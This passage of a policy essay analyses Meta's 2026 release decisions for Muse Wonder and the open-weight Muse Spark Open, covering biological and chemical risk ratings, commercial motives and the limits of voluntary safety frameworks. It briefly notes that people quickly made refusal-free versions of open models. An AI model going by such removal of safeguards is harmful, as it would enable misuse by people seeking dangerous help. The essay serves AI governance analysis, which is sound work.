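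Meta sells access to Muse Wonder through its API and offers Muse Wonder Full to subscribers of its coding product. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) said that the company had followed its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that a full safety report would come soon.

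Muse Spark Open, released three days later, has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported that two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model. A small criminal group could easily afford these computers, though they would be expensive for a household. This weakens the argument that only well-resourced groups can misuse a large open model.

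### How did the open version pass?

According to Mint, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and met release criteria derived from the Superintelligence Scaling Framework. As of mid-October 2026, Meta does not appear to have published that framework or a safety report on the open model. California's SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change to such a framework, so the text may have been forthcoming.

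The claim needs explaining, because Meta had rated the original Muse Spark high before safeguards. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported that Meta made the open model from a later version, 1.2, and improved versions of a model rarely contain less knowledge of biology than earlier ones.

Meta might have removed the dangerous knowledge from the model itself, which would be the most reassuring explanation. It might also have run more demanding tests and found that the model helped less than it had feared, since the high rating meant only that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution. Or it might have compared the model with open models already available. In April it had tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on practical obstacles to making and using weapons. The best of the three scored 56.3 on biological threats, against Muse Spark's 50.0,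 and 53.3 on chemical threats, against 66.7. The two tied on carrying out an attack. These results suggest that releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added little biological risk, but only when measured against existing models, a shifting standard that Meta had partly abandoned.

The least reassuring explanation is that Meta relied on the extra safety training. Transformer noted in September 2025 that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss, people had made hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. A good safety report would show how Muse Spark Open performed after Meta trained it to comply.

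### Safety or commerce?

Meta had both a safety motive and a commercial motive for keeping Muse Spark closed. It had found a dangerous capability, and it had just spent billions of dollars to catch up with companies that sell access to their models. The launch alone can't show which motive mattered more.

The order of events suggests that commercial interests mattered a good deal. In 2024 Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that publishing would become a harder decision if the model became more of the product itself. He began to speak more cautiously in July 2025, soon after Llama 4's failure and well before Meta tested the finished Muse Spark. By October 2026 Meta was charging for its best models, so the model had become more of the product.

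Meta spends the same amount on training whether or not it publishes the weights, so the cost of training explains less about that decision than it may seem to. Publishing the weights loses Meta paying customers. That mattered little when Meta had nothing to sell and Llama 4 was behind its competitors, but it matters more for a model like Muse Wonder, which Meta claims is at the frontier.

Competition with China is the best explanation for the partial return to openness. Fortune reported that Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, and opposed restricting access to foreign models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported that Wang expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted the centre of that work to stay in the United States. In Meta's own results, cited by Arab48, Muse Spark Open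 scored 76.4 on a coding test against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but did better on a test of using tools. Meta gave up less by publishing its model because the main open competitor was already free and in some ways better.

Safety probably affected how Meta released the model. Meta took nine weeks instead of a few and added safety training, which would have been unnecessary if it cared only about market share. But the delay also gave Meta time to have a stronger model to sell when it gave this one away. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Commercial interests seem to explain most of Meta's turn to closed models. Safety may explain some of the delay, and it alone would have been enough reason to withhold Muse Spark.

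### Meta's best case

Meta can fairly say that it never promised to release every model. In 2023 it held back the 34B version of Llama 2 because it had not tested it enough, and it declined to release Voicebox, a model that could imitate voices, because people might misuse it. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he would not release a model if a change in its abilities made doing so irresponsible. When Meta first rated a model as high risk in its own tests, it kept the model on its servers. It then released a small model, spent six months on an open version of the larger one, and kept its strongest models closed.

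This is close to what several safety strategists had asked for. Karnofsky wanted precautions to begin when a model crossed a tripwire, Mowshowitz wanted some limit on openness, and Toner wanted defenders to have time before an ability spread. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang said he was proud of Meta's safety work, including "delaying the launch of Muse for months", but he did not say which Muse model he meant.

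The argument fits Meta's actions better than it fits the company's reasons for them. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that wide access was the safer way to handle powerful AI. By that reasoning, Meta has more reason to release a model the more powerful it is, and Muse Wonder should be open. He could answer that biological weapons are an exception, as he partly admitted to Patel, but then the exception already covers Meta's best models. His case against concentrated power also applies to Meta, now that it controls Muse Wonder as tightly as OpenAI controls its own models.

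### Relying on a voluntary promise

Meta mostly kept its promises to publish documents. It published the framework before the Paris summit and the report on Muse Spark after the launch, though late. Its promise to withhold a dangerous model is harder to assess, because there is no known case in which that promise conflicted with its commercial interest. The clearest test would be a model that Meta wanted to give away but rated too dangerous to publish. Muse Spark 1.2 might have been such a model, but Meta said it had passed and then published it.

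A planner who depends on an if-then commitment should check who controls the danger that triggers it and the precaution that follows. Meta can change both, and did so the day before launching Muse Spark. Its Chief AI Officer, who leads the work on the models, can also approve a deployment. Meta has internal reviewers and a board that oversees compliance, but no outsider can block a release under this framework.

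Even a promise that Meta kept perfectly would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments.

The timing of safety reports also matters more for open models. Meta published its report on Muse Spark 20 days after launch, when critics could still have persuaded it to strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. If Meta published a report on Muse Spark Open 20 days after releasing the weights, it would be too late for either, so outside testers would need access to the model and Meta's evidence before the release.
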